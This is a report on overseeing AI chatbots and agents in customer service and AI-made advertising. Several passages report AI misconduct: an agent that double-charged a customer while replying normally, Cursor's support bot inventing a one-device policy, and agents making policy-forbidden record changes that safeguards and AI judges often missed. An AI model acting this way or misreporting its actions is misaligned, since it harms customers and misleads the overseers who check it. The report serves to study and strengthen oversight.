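An AI agent can also give a good reply after doing the wrong thing. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its message to the customer was fine, and the error was visible only in the customer's loyalty points, which had doubled. Anyone testing an agent therefore has to check the records it changed as well as the conversation.

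An AI agent can also leave correct records after a faulty conversation. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agents reached the right outcome in 69% of 840 runs, but did so while following the required process in only 14%. An agent might, for example, file a payment dispute correctly but not tell the customer that she must confirm it in writing. The grading was strict, since failing one requirement of any importance failed the whole run, and a failed run is not necessarily illegal. Even so, a bank that checked only outcomes would have missed most of the faults.

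The tests can be wrong. According to Princeton's page on the original τ-bench airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. The retailer could make the same mistake if it marked its chatbot against last year's returns policy. Its own test is still more useful than any published score if someone who knows the current policy has checked the answers.

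### Approved documents and Cursor's invented policy

Most companies try to restrict a support chatbot to documents they have approved. This works only if the documents are correct and the chatbot declines to answer when they do not contain the answer. The retailer could keep its documents correct by giving every article an owner and, for temporary offers, an expiry date. Its Christmas article would then have dropped out of the search in January without anyone having to remember to remove it.

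Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had trouble with the second condition in April 2025. Some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed support and got a reply from "Sam", who said that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Other users read about this on Reddit, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote in a public reply, "We have no such policy." He said an AI support bot had given the wrong answer and that the company was investigating whether a recent security change was logging people out. Cursor refunded the user and began labeling AI replies in its support email.

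PYMNTS points out that an invented policy looks real to customers because it arrives through the company's own support channel. Cursor's bot also caused harm by explaining a possible fault as a policy, which gave users a reason to stop reporting it. An AI label would have made users more suspicious of the reply, but it would not have helped Cursor's engineers learn that people were being logged out. A rule that sends any new technical problem without a matching help article to an employee would have been a better safeguard.

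### Limits on what the AI may promise or pay

A company can write "never offer more than 10% off" in the chatbot's instructions, but the model may not follow them. It is safer to put the limit in other software, such as a payment system that rejects any larger discount, because customers can't change that system's response by persuading the chatbot. But such software can't easily take back a promise the chatbot has already made, as BMW Toronto discovered when its chatbot named a price for a used car. A chatbot that quotes prices should therefore copy them from an approved list instead of generating them.

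An AI agent needs limits on its total payments as well as on each payment. The retailer might let its agent refund up to $100 without approval, but a thousand mistaken refunds of $90 would cost $90,000. The retailer also needs a limit per customer and a daily limit, after which the agent stops and an employee investigates.

Another approach separates preparing an action from carrying it out. In Yu and colleagues' standard arrangement, the agent drafts a request, the customer confirms the details, and separate software submits it only if the details match. This prevents the agent from acting without the customer's agreement, but it doesn't establish whether the customer is entitled to what she agreed to.

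More elaborate safeguards can fail because they lack basic information. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. Without safeguards, agents changed a customer's records when the policy forbade it in 11.1% of conversations, mostly in the airline tasks. Im then added up to three safeguards, which checked the evidence before a change, asked the agent to correct a rejected change, or stopped and handed the case to a person. None significantly reduced the forbidden changes. In the conversations Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because they relied on a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved her identity. A fixed limit on refunds is cruder, but it needs only the refund amount.

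### When to hand over to a person

Hand-off rules determine when the AI must transfer a conversation to a service employee. Companies commonly combine several triggers, since each misses something.

| Trigger | Example at the retailer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | She asks for a person | Customers who believe a wrong answer |
| Topic | A coffee machine has burned someone | Unusual wording that hides the topic |
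| Low confidence | The search finds no article, or two that disagree | Wrong answers that seem well supported |
| Money at stake | A refund above $100 | Small errors that affect many customers |

Customers should be able to reach a person by asking once, and in some cases European law gives them a right to one.

Confidence is the hardest trigger to use well. In Kelly and colleagues' study, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. An AI model labelled the answers, so the figures are approximate, but most wrong answers evidently came without any warning. The retailer should rely less on how certain the chatbot sounds and more on whether its search found a current article that answers the question.

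It also matters whether a rule is fixed or left to the AI to interpret. Intercom's documentation for its support chatbot, Fin, describes fixed rules based on data about the customer or conversation, and plain-language guidance that the AI interprets. Fixed rules are more predictable when money is involved, while guidance is better for things that are hard to define in advance, such as a customer becoming upset.

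The employee who takes over needs enough information to continue without starting again:

- the full conversation, with a short summary;
- the customer's order, and whether she has proved her identity;
- anything the AI has promised, and the article it relied on;
- any action it has taken, such as a refund it has started;
- the reason for the hand-off.

Im's safeguards failed without some of these facts, and an employee would probably do no better. If the conversation about the coffee machine reaches an employee with only the note "asks about a return", the employee will tell the customer that she has thirty days, contradicting what the chatbot told her. If the employee can see that the chatbot promised sixty, the retailer can decide whether to honour that promise before the customer posts the machine.

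A hand-off also needs an employee to receive it. If nobody is on duty at night, the chatbot should take the customer's details and say when an employee will reply, instead of guessing at an answer.

### Live monitoring at Alibaba

The best evidence on live monitoring comes from Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial of 647 Taobao service employees in August 2024. About half supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while answering their other customers themselves. The rest handled every chat in the usual way. Software alerted the supervising employees when a question was beyond the AI or a customer seemed frustrated, and they could also step in without an alert.

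The standard enquiries took 16.8% less time with the AI, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. But customers' ratings of these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of the other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because employees could give them more attention.

Employees took over about two thirds of the 11,069 chats that the AI began. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of takeover with similar chats that a person had handled from the start.

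| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a question beyond the AI | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Employee stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
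| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Employees could make up for the AI's lack of knowledge but had much less success with frustrated customers. The software tended to detect frustration late in the chat. When employees took over these chats, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and proposed fewer solutions than in other chats they took over, perhaps because they thought the conversation was beyond saving.

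The harm from late takeovers is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Alibaba randomly assigned which employees worked with the AI, but not which customers became frustrated. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a human too, and comparing matched chats can't fully account for that. Pay may also have affected the results, since employees apparently earned a quality bonus only on the chats they handled alone. The AI was a 2024 system, and a current one would probably need employees to take over less often.

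Still, a company shouldn't wait until a customer is angry to alert an employee. The retailer could set an alert for the second time a customer repeats a question, when she is probably confused but still willing to be helped. Employees also need time to respond. Those at Alibaba were handling about three chats at once, so they could hardly have watched every AI conversation closely.

### Reading a sample of conversations

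Some errors pass through all of these measures because nothing seems wrong at the time. Companies look for them by reading a sample of finished conversations. For example, a company might have 100,000 conversations a month, of which 500 (0.5%) contain an error. If its employees read a random 2%, they will spend 100 hours reading 2,000 conversations, at three minutes each, and see about 10 of the errors.

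Ten errors give only a rough idea of the error rate. The number will vary between about 4 and 17 from month to month by chance alone, so a fall from 12 to 8 doesn't show that the underlying error rate has fallen.

Random samples are particularly poor at finding rare faults. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong return period ten times a month and employees review a random 2% of conversations. The chance that they review none of those ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the company has only about an 18% chance of finding the fault in a given month. Even after three months, it is more likely than not to have missed it. To have a 90% chance of finding the fault within a month, employees would need to read about a fifth of all conversations. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they read, but in practice they miss some.

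Risk-based sampling uses the same hours more effectively by concentrating on conversations where an error is likely or expensive. Suppose 5,000 of the conversations concern returns and refunds. If employees read 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 95,000, their chance of finding the wrong return period rises from 18% to about 89%, but their chance of finding an equally rare fault on another topic falls to about 10%. The company should keep some random reviews, since it can't know in advance where every error will be.

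Automated checking can cover every conversation. Suppose a program flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. In 100,000 conversations with 500 errors, it would flag 400 of the errors and 4,975 correct conversations. An employee reading the flagged conversations would find an error in about one of every 13, compared with one in 200 in a random sample, but would still have to read more than 5,000 conversations.

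The program may also miss the most serious errors. Many companies use a second AI model to judge transcripts. Im found that such a judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but agreed with the test's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 cases. The judge approved at least 10 of them, and a stronger model approved 6. When Im gave the stronger model the policy document, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations.

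A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was allowed with whether one had occurred. This was easier than it would be in a real company, because the test's answer key specified which changes were allowed. But the retailer can write similar rules for anything it can define exactly, such as a rule that lists every refund paid more than thirty days after delivery. The AI judge is more useful for things a rule cannot measure, such as whether the chatbot answered the question.

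### Correcting the source of an error

When a reviewer finds the sixty-day answer, the chatbot manager should trace it to its source, as they would after a complaint. If the vendor's search is at fault, the retailer could have the chatbot pass every question about returns to a person until the vendor fixes the search. An instruction to "be more careful about returns" would not fix the cause.

The chatbot manager should then add the customer's question to the test set and rerun the whole set, because a fix can break something else. Rerunning it is also worthwhile whenever the vendor changes the model or the search.

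Removing the old Christmas article doesn't help customers who have already read the wrong answer. If the chatbot gave that answer ten times a month from January to June, about sixty people may be relying on it. The retailer can search its records for conversations that used the article and write to those customers before they pay to return anything. It can only do this if its software records which article the chatbot used for each answer, so a company should ask about that before buying the software.

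### When the AI advises employees instead

Several companies have given the AI a smaller role, suggesting replies that an employee can send, edit or ignore. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 technical support employees as their company introduced such an assistant. Employees with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled employees gained the most, while the best became only slightly faster and the quality of their work declined a little. The company introduced the tool gradually instead of assigning it at random, so the evidence is a little weaker than that from a randomised trial.

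Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report such a trial with 5,940 relatively new employees at Taobao in early 2024. Those with access to suggestions identified customers' problems 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points out of five. These effects look small partly because employees used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Among employees who used suggestions because they had access to them, Ni and colleagues estimate that using one in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points.

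However, customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, so the suggestions made the service quicker and more pleasant without resolving more problems. A company that looked only at ratings would miss this. Among the fifth of employees with the best previous ratings, ratings fell and more customers came back, perhaps because these employees spent longer on other chats before returning to each customer.

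Employees sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them, though the figures don't measure how often they checked the suggestions first.

### Staffing reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Supervision and hand-offs require employees, and two companies found they had underestimated the need for them. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. By Klarna's figures, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and reduced repeat enquiries by 25%.

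In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, although some accounts treat the change as Klarna abandoning AI. Later that year, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 employees.

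In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and let the employees keep their jobs, conceding that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

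Neither company published enough data to establish how well its AI answered questions. Managers might also overestimate how much labour AI saves if they count conversations instead of hours. Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 600 are easy and take an employee four minutes each, while 400 are hard and take ten. If the AI handles all the easy ones, it takes over 60% of the conversations but only 37.5% of the work. The remaining employees will also have a harder job, with fewer easy conversations between the difficult ones. A company would do better to wait to cut jobs until the total hours of human work have stayed lower for several months, including a busy season.

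### Utah's acne prescriptions

A company can reduce human review gradually as it learns how well the AI performs. A pilot in Utah is an example from medicine. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

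The number of patients limits what the pilot can establish at each stage. If the physicians found no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200.

Few support chatbots operate under conditions like Nolla's. The company can't loosen the arrangement on its own, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all the parties for any change to its safety protocol. The agreement lasts twelve months from launch. It makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or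 legal harm from the AI's output.

The retailer could copy the stages for refunds. An employee would approve the first 100, check the next 400 the day after payment, and review a weekly sample after that. The retailer should decide before it starts how many errors would delay the next stage, because a delay will be harder to accept once everyone is used to the time saved. It should also go back to approving each refund after a major change to the model, since the earlier results are for a system customers no longer use.

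## How is AI-made marketing checked, and who answers for it?

A company can check an AI-written advertisement before anyone sees it, which it usually can't do with a chatbot's replies. The most important check is whether evidence supports each factual claim. If a published claim is false, regulators usually hold the advertiser responsible, even when software assembled the advertisement and nobody at the company saw it. In the EU, the company may also have to label realistic AI images, and some kinds of text that no competent person has reviewed.

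### From brief to publication

Suppose the retailer wants to advertise its $400 coffee machine. The marketing manager gives an AI tool a short brief, and the tool returns a realistic image of a woman drinking coffee in a sunny kitchen, a voice-over, and a few lines of text. The manager's first job is to pick out every factual claim in the text and look for evidence to support it.

| Claim in the AI's draft | What the retailer's files contain | Decision |
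|---|---|---|
| "Coffee you'll look forward to" | Nothing, but this is an opinion | Keep |
| "Ready in 25 seconds" | A manufacturer's test that began with a warm machine | Add "once warm" |
| "Uses 30% less energy than other machines" | A test against the manufacturer's previous model only | Name that model |
| "Dishwasher-safe jug" | A manual with instructions to wash the jug by hand | Delete |
| "Loved by thousands" | 412 customer reviews | Give the real number and average rating |

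The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before publishing them. British advertisers must also hold evidence in advance. An AI tool's statement that the jug is dishwasher-safe is not evidence. The manager could save time by listing the approved claims in the brief and telling the tool to use no others, but would still need to check the draft because the tool may add others anyway.

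The retailer also needs the right to use the image and the voice. It should check that the tool's terms allow commercial use, that the woman does not resemble a recognisable person, and that the voice does not imitate an actor without their consent. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz points out in its *Update on AI transparency in advertising* that an advertisement copying a celebrity's face or voice will usually involve personal data, so data protection law applies too. Some vendors promise to cover copyright claims over their tools' output, but that promise would not help with a false statement about a jug.

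Next, a brand reviewer compares the image with the actual machine, since an image generator may add a button or make the finish look better than it is, and checks the name, price and tone. A lawyer or trained colleague then looks for problems that are harder to see, such as an unfair comparison with a competitor or a discount offered without its conditions.

Software can do some of the checking. ISBA's *The Marketers Framework for AI Enabled Content Creation* (2026), from the trade body for British advertisers, lists tasks that AI can support, including checking material against brand style and local law and sending it to the right people for approval. A program can reliably catch an old logo or a banned word, but it can't check whether the jug needs washing by hand unless somebody gives it the manual.

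Before publication, the retailer decides whether anything needs an AI label and files a record. The record should contain the exact version to be published, the evidence for each claim, the AI tool used, and the names of those who approved the claims, the image and the final version. Approval should apply only to that version, because a later edit can restore a deleted claim.

A small shop can do all this with one or two people. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) has a version for small businesses. It is voluntary, and advertisers, agencies and media companies drew it up under a joint taskforce with the British government.

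### Where the checks have failed

Shortly before the 2025 Super Bowl, Google released an advertisement in which a Wisconsin cheese seller used Gemini, Google's AI model, to write a product description. According to the text on screen, Gouda accounted for 50% to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. After a travel blogger pointed out that this was wrong, a Google executive replied that it was not a hallucination, because several websites gave the same figure. Google then removed the figure from the advertisement.

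The check for evidence failed. Nobody seems to have looked for the data behind the number, and finding it on several websites shows only that people have repeated it. The Verge later found the same description on an archived copy of the shop's website from 2020, years before Gemini existed, so the AI may not have written the false claim. Even so, marketers should check a claim the same way whoever wrote it.

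According to Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading*, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) upheld 22 complaints in March 2026 about an advertisement for WiggyDog, a robot toy dog. The voice-over claimed that the toy had fooled a neighbour who was a vet. The ASA thought that the video appeared to show real or AI-generated puppies, and the company provided no evidence that the toy looked or behaved like them. A simple check of the video against the toy would have shown whether the two matched. An AI label would not have solved the problem, because customers would still have expected the toy to resemble the one in the video.

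The clothing company Superdry published a broader claim than its evidence supported. Its Google advertisement promised "a wardrobe that combines style and sustainability". The regulator ASA found in *Supergroup Internet Ltd* (2025) that customers would probably take this to mean that none of Superdry's products did any environmental harm, from manufacture to disposal. Superdry could show that 64% of its garments, footwear and accessories contained some sustainably sourced material, and it had certificates for individual products.

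Superdry had run the advertisement through Performance Max, Google's automated campaign system, which sent customers to different pages depending on their search. A qualification on one product page would therefore not have reached everyone who saw the claim. The ruling does not establish whether a person or an AI wrote the wording, but AI could make this kind of mistake more common. Gowling WLG's *UK ASA rules unqualified sustainable fashion Google ads misleading* warns that tools which judge wording by how well the advertisement performs may push companies towards claims that break the rules. For example, "Sustainable style" will probably attract more clicks than "64% of our products contain some sustainably sourced material".

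### How much AI content do companies review?

In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents at organisations that used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use. About the same share said employees reviewed a fifth or less. The question covered chatbot replies as well as marketing, so companies may well review a larger share of their advertisements than these figures suggest.

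A survey of marketers is more reassuring. Ahrefs, which sells marketing software, reported in 2025 that 97% of the companies it surveyed edited or reviewed AI content. The two results are compatible, because a company can have a review process and still publish a lot that nobody has read. Neither survey measured how carefully people read the content. In another 2025 survey, by the advertising trade body IAB, more than 70% of marketers said they had experienced an AI-related incident such as a hallucination or biased content, but fewer than 35% planned to spend more on oversight.

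AI also gives reviewers more to read. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral measured this in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, a field experiment released in March 2025. They randomly assigned about 2,300 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent that could exchange messages, edit text and generate images. The participants produced about 11,000 advertisements.

People working with AI produced 60% more per person. Their text was better, but teams of two humans made better images. Ju and Aral then ran advertisements from the experiment on the social network X, where users saw them about five million times. The advertisements made with AI performed about as well overall as those made by two people.

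Those results are good evidence that AI can speed up advertising work without making the advertisements less effective. Ju and Aral measured quality and clicks but did not check facts, so the results are not evidence that the advertisements were accurate. People working with AI also did 20% less direct editing of the text. That could be sensible if the AI's text needed less work, but it also gave them fewer chances to notice a doubtful claim.

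If a retailer's reviewer has five hours a week to check 20 advertisements, each gets 15 minutes. If the marketing team uses AI to produce 60% more, there are 32 to check, and each gets a little over nine minutes. A company that uses AI to make more advertisements should therefore budget for more reviewing or not publish everything it makes.

### When nobody sees the finished advertisement

Many companies upload headlines, descriptions and images to an advertising system, which combines them and selects a version for each viewer. The companies don't approve each advertisement. If a retailer supplies ten headlines, five descriptions and eight images, and the system uses one of each, it can make 400 advertisements. Reviewing all 400 at three minutes each would take 20 hours, while reviewing the 23 parts at the same rate would take little more than an hour.

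But an advertisement can be false even when each of its parts is correct. "Half price this week" may be true of the retailer's coffee grinder, but it is false beside a picture of the coffee machine. As well as approving each part, the retailer needs rules for which parts can appear together, so that the offer runs only with the grinder.

Checking ads gets harder when the system also writes the headlines. Phlo Clinic, a British online health service, used Google's Dynamic Search Ads, a format that generates headlines automatically. In December 2024 the format produced the headline "Weight loss Injections". All weight-loss injections available in Britain are prescription-only medicines, which companies may not advertise to the public. Phlo told the ASA that the wording had appeared inadvertently, but the ruling *Phlo Technologies Ltd* still found that Phlo had broken the rules.

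Google explained that the format draws on the advertiser's own website and that advertisers choose whether to use it. The check that failed was therefore the legal review of what the system could advertise. Before the campaign, Phlo could have checked its website for pages about prescription medicines and excluded them. Phlo removed the advertisements and tightened its review process, but nobody could approve the finished headlines in advance, so an internal review works only if it covers the system's settings.

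Google's automated system placed an ad for the lingerie company Stripe & Stare, showing a model with an unbuttoned top, on a gaming website. According to the ASA's *AI and Deepfakes*, the regulator ruled that the image presented her as a stereotypical sexual object, that the ad was poorly targeted, and that the advertiser was still primarily responsible. A company that has approved an image for its own shop may therefore need to approve it separately for use elsewhere.

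For automated campaigns, a company should approve the pages the system may draw on, set the wording of any claim about health, safety, price or the environment, and exclude products it may not advertise. It should also check a sample of the advertisements customers see, and could begin with the versions shown most often, since an error in one of those reaches the most people. Rare versions would still go largely unchecked, so a company that cannot tolerate even an occasional error, such as a medicine seller, is probably better off without automatic headlines.

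### When an AI image or voice is a deepfake

In the EU, a company may have to tell customers that AI made an advertisement even if everything in it is true. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label deepfakes. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, the term covers any AI-generated or altered image, video or recording that closely resembles a person, object, place, entity or event that exists or plausibly could exist, and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

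The woman in the retailer's advertisement may therefore be a deepfake even though she is not a copy of anyone. Gleiss Lutz reads the guidelines the same way and adds that an anonymous voice can also qualify if it sounds real. The Commission counts the involvement of real human beings as part of authenticity, so a realistic synthetic woman could mislead customers about whether a real person was involved, even if they know that people in advertisements are often models.

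| What the retailer might publish | Is it a deepfake? |
|---|---|
| A realistic, AI-generated woman drinking coffee | Probably |
| An AI image that makes the machine look better than it is | Yes |
| A real photograph of the machine against an AI-generated kitchen | No, unless it misleads people about the machine |
| A photograph with AI colour correction | Usually not |
| Talking mice that praise the coffee | No |

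The labelling requirement can apply even if the retailer does not intend to deceive anyone. The retailer must consider the audience it can reasonably expect, including children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead. It must place the label where people will notice it by the time they first see or hear the content. The hidden marker that AI tools add for detection software does not count as this label, because customers can't see it.

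A lighter duty applies to deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, where the label must not spoil the work. Gleiss Lutz concludes that nothing with a primarily commercial purpose qualifies. The European Commission, however, accepts that some advertisements might be evidently creative. It excludes content that is recognisably and exclusively commercial, such as a video of a synthetic influencer testing a real product. The retailer's kitchen scene would probably not qualify, because it exists to sell a coffee machine.

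As with chatbots, disclosing the use of AI doesn't excuse a misleading message. For example, according to Gleiss Lutz, a company can label a video of a celebrity as AI-generated and still mislead customers into thinking that the celebrity endorses the product.

ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* explains that the British advertising codes contain no rules specific to AI. Their ordinary rules were still enough to deal with the robot dog case.

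### Which advertising text needs a label

Article 50(4) has different rules for text and images. Deployers must label AI-generated or altered text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission lists politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety among these matters. A chatbot's answer to one customer isn't published in this sense, so the rule doesn't cover it.

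Ordinary product descriptions fall outside the rule because details such as the size of a water tank are not subjects for public debate. But the European Commission excludes advertisements and product descriptions only where they make no claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Gleiss Lutz says a label might be required for health claims about a food supplement, safety promises for an insurance policy or environmental claims about a consumer product.

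The Commission does not say that every product page with an environmental claim informs the public on a matter of public interest, and a retailer could argue that "made with recycled plastic" only describes a coffee machine. But I doubt many companies would want to test that argument, because they can avoid the label by reviewing the text properly, and they need to check such claims anyway.

### What counts as human review

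The exception applies only if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. There is no such exception for deepfakes, so the retailer would still have to label the synthetic woman even if its staff had carefully reviewed the content.

The European Commission describes human review as a process in which one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of a text. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control requires somebody with authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have a review policy, use another AI system as the reviewer, or approve a text without engaging with it. The automated legal checks in ISBA's list could therefore help a reviewer but could not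 replace one.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The company must make the identity and contact details of the responsible person, function or organisation easy to find, for example in its website's legal information.

For example, the retailer's AI tool might write on the coffee machine's product page, "The housing is 80% recycled plastic, and the machine uses 40% less electricity than last year's model." Both are sustainability claims, so the retailer assumes the rule applies.

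The product manager knows the machine and compares the text with the manufacturer's certificate and test report. The certificate supports the 80%, but the test showed a saving of 14%, so she corrects the savings figure and approves the page. The retailer's website names the company as the responsible publisher and gives its contact details. The retailer publishes the page exactly as she approved it. This meets the requirements, so the page needs no AI label.

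Now suppose that, after she approves the text, a colleague asks the AI tool to shorten it for a banner. The tool returns "The sustainable coffee machine, made from recycled plastic", and the colleague publishes it after checking the spelling. The tool has dropped the 80% figure and added a much broader claim. Under the guidelines, any substantive AI change after approval ends the exception, so the retailer must either have the new version reviewed or label it. Even with a label, the banner could be misleading for the same reason as Superdry's advertisement.

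Under the rule about later changes, approval of an environmental claim doesn't cover new versions that an automated campaign writes for each search. Selecting whole sentences from an approved list would probably be safer, because the AI would not alter text that a person had checked. The retailer would still need to make sure that combining the sentences doesn't change their meaning.

The European Commission has also approved a voluntary code that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. Companies that sign it must describe their review arrangements and identify who is editorially responsible, but they don't have to document each review. This spares them a lot of paperwork, but it may make it hard for an authority to tell whether anyone properly reviewed a particular text. A careful company should therefore keep a note of what the reviewer checked.

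### Brand, agency, tool and platform

Four kinds of company may contribute to one advertisement: the brand that sells the product, the agency that makes the ad, the company that provides the AI tool, and the platform that shows the ad.

Responsibility for the EU's labels depends on who decides whether and how to use AI. In an example from the European Commission, a brand commissions an advertisement and leaves decisions about AI to the agency. The brand is not a deployer, so the labelling duty falls on the agency. If a retailer's own marketing team uses an AI tool, the retailer is the deployer, even if it brings in a freelancer to operate the tool under its control. Its individual employees are not deployers.

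A platform that only shows other companies' advertisements has no labelling duty under Article 50(4), though the Commission encourages it to preserve labels. The deployer should therefore take reasonable steps to keep the label in place, for example through its contracts with distributors. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* recommends reviewing contracts with agencies and distributors so that whoever decides to use AI has the duty to label. That would suit the retailer, but the retailer should also require the agency to disclose any use of AI, because otherwise it may be unable to tell whether an image in its campaign needs a label.

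A brand that delegates the label is still responsible for the claims. Under the British advertising code, the advertiser has primary responsibility, but agencies and publishers must also comply. The law firm Lewis Silkin concludes from the Stripe & Stare, Phlo and Superdry rulings that automation does not reduce the advertiser's duties.

The ASA has applied this principle very broadly. Golden Vape listed e-cigarettes on eBay, and a separate shopping site automatically turned the listing into a Google advertisement that broke British restrictions on promoting them. Golden Vape said it had never advertised through Google or any other platform, but the ASA still held it responsible, according to RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen*.

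The ruling against Golden Vape seems harsh, since the company had apparently chosen neither the tool nor the advertisement. It is easier to defend because the ASA cannot impose fines and usually tells the company not to run the advertisement again. A large penalty on the same facts would be much harder to justify. Phlo's position was weaker because it had chosen the automated format and could have turned it off.

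In the United States, the FTC can also pursue advertising agencies. It considers how much an agency helped prepare a deceptive advertisement and whether the agency knew or should have known that the claims were false. An advertising agency can't simply rely on its client's assurance that evidence exists. If the retailer's agency used AI to write "dishwasher-safe" and never asked for the manual, the FTC could pursue both the agency and the retailer.

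The FTC's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, also covers AI-generated reviews. A business may not create a testimonial from a customer who does not exist or who never used the product, and knowing violations can cost more than $50,000 each. If the retailer asked its AI tool for "five happy customer quotes", it would have to replace them with real ones, even if an employee had checked them against the coffee machine's specifications.

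It is less clear when the maker of the AI tool is responsible. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed reviews from very little information. Some subscribers had used it to generate tens of thousands of reviews. The resulting order barred Rytr from offering a review-generating service. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025 because it concluded that its complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The ban on fake reviews still applies to the businesses that use them.

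American platforms generally have legal protection from claims over what their advertisers write. That protection is easier to justify when a platform only carries an advertisement than when its AI helps write it. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest to continue a lawsuit against Meta over fraudulent advertisements that used his likeness, partly because the two sides disputed whether Meta's advertising tools had contributed to the advertisements' content. If courts eventually hold platforms responsible for what those tools add, a company like the retailer may be able to share the cost with the platform, but for now it should assume that it will be held responsible for its own advertisements.

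## Does human review catch AI errors?

Human review catches some AI errors, but an approval step is much less reliable than it appears. In recent experiments, reviewers caught between about a third and four fifths of the errors, depending largely on whether they could see the right answer next to the wrong one. Hardly any of this research comes from customer service or marketing, so the exact figures may not apply there.

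### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the retailer now has the AI draft replies for a service employee to approve. A draft tells a customer that she has sixty days to return her coffee machine. To catch the error, the employee has to know that the policy allows thirty, or be suspicious enough to check. Checking takes time and requires access to the current policy. If the screen shows the old Christmas article as the draft's source, checking that source will make the draft look correct.

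An employee who reviews AI drafts also needs the authority to reject them, even when the queue is long. Errors have to be frequent enough to keep the employee's attention, because someone who has just approved four hundred correct drafts has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

Employees who know the policies best gain the least from AI assistance, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in technical support. A company may therefore be tempted to give AI drafts to newer staff, who are less likely to know when a draft is wrong.

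### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output too readily, affects even people who know enough to correct it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it. For example, an employee sends the draft with the sixty-day error while the correct policy is open in another window. In errors of omission, people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. If a customer mentions that her machine sparked and the draft discusses only the refund, the employee may forget to tell her to unplug it.

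*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy dropped with wrong suggestions even among very experienced radiologists, who rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell further, from 80% to 20%.

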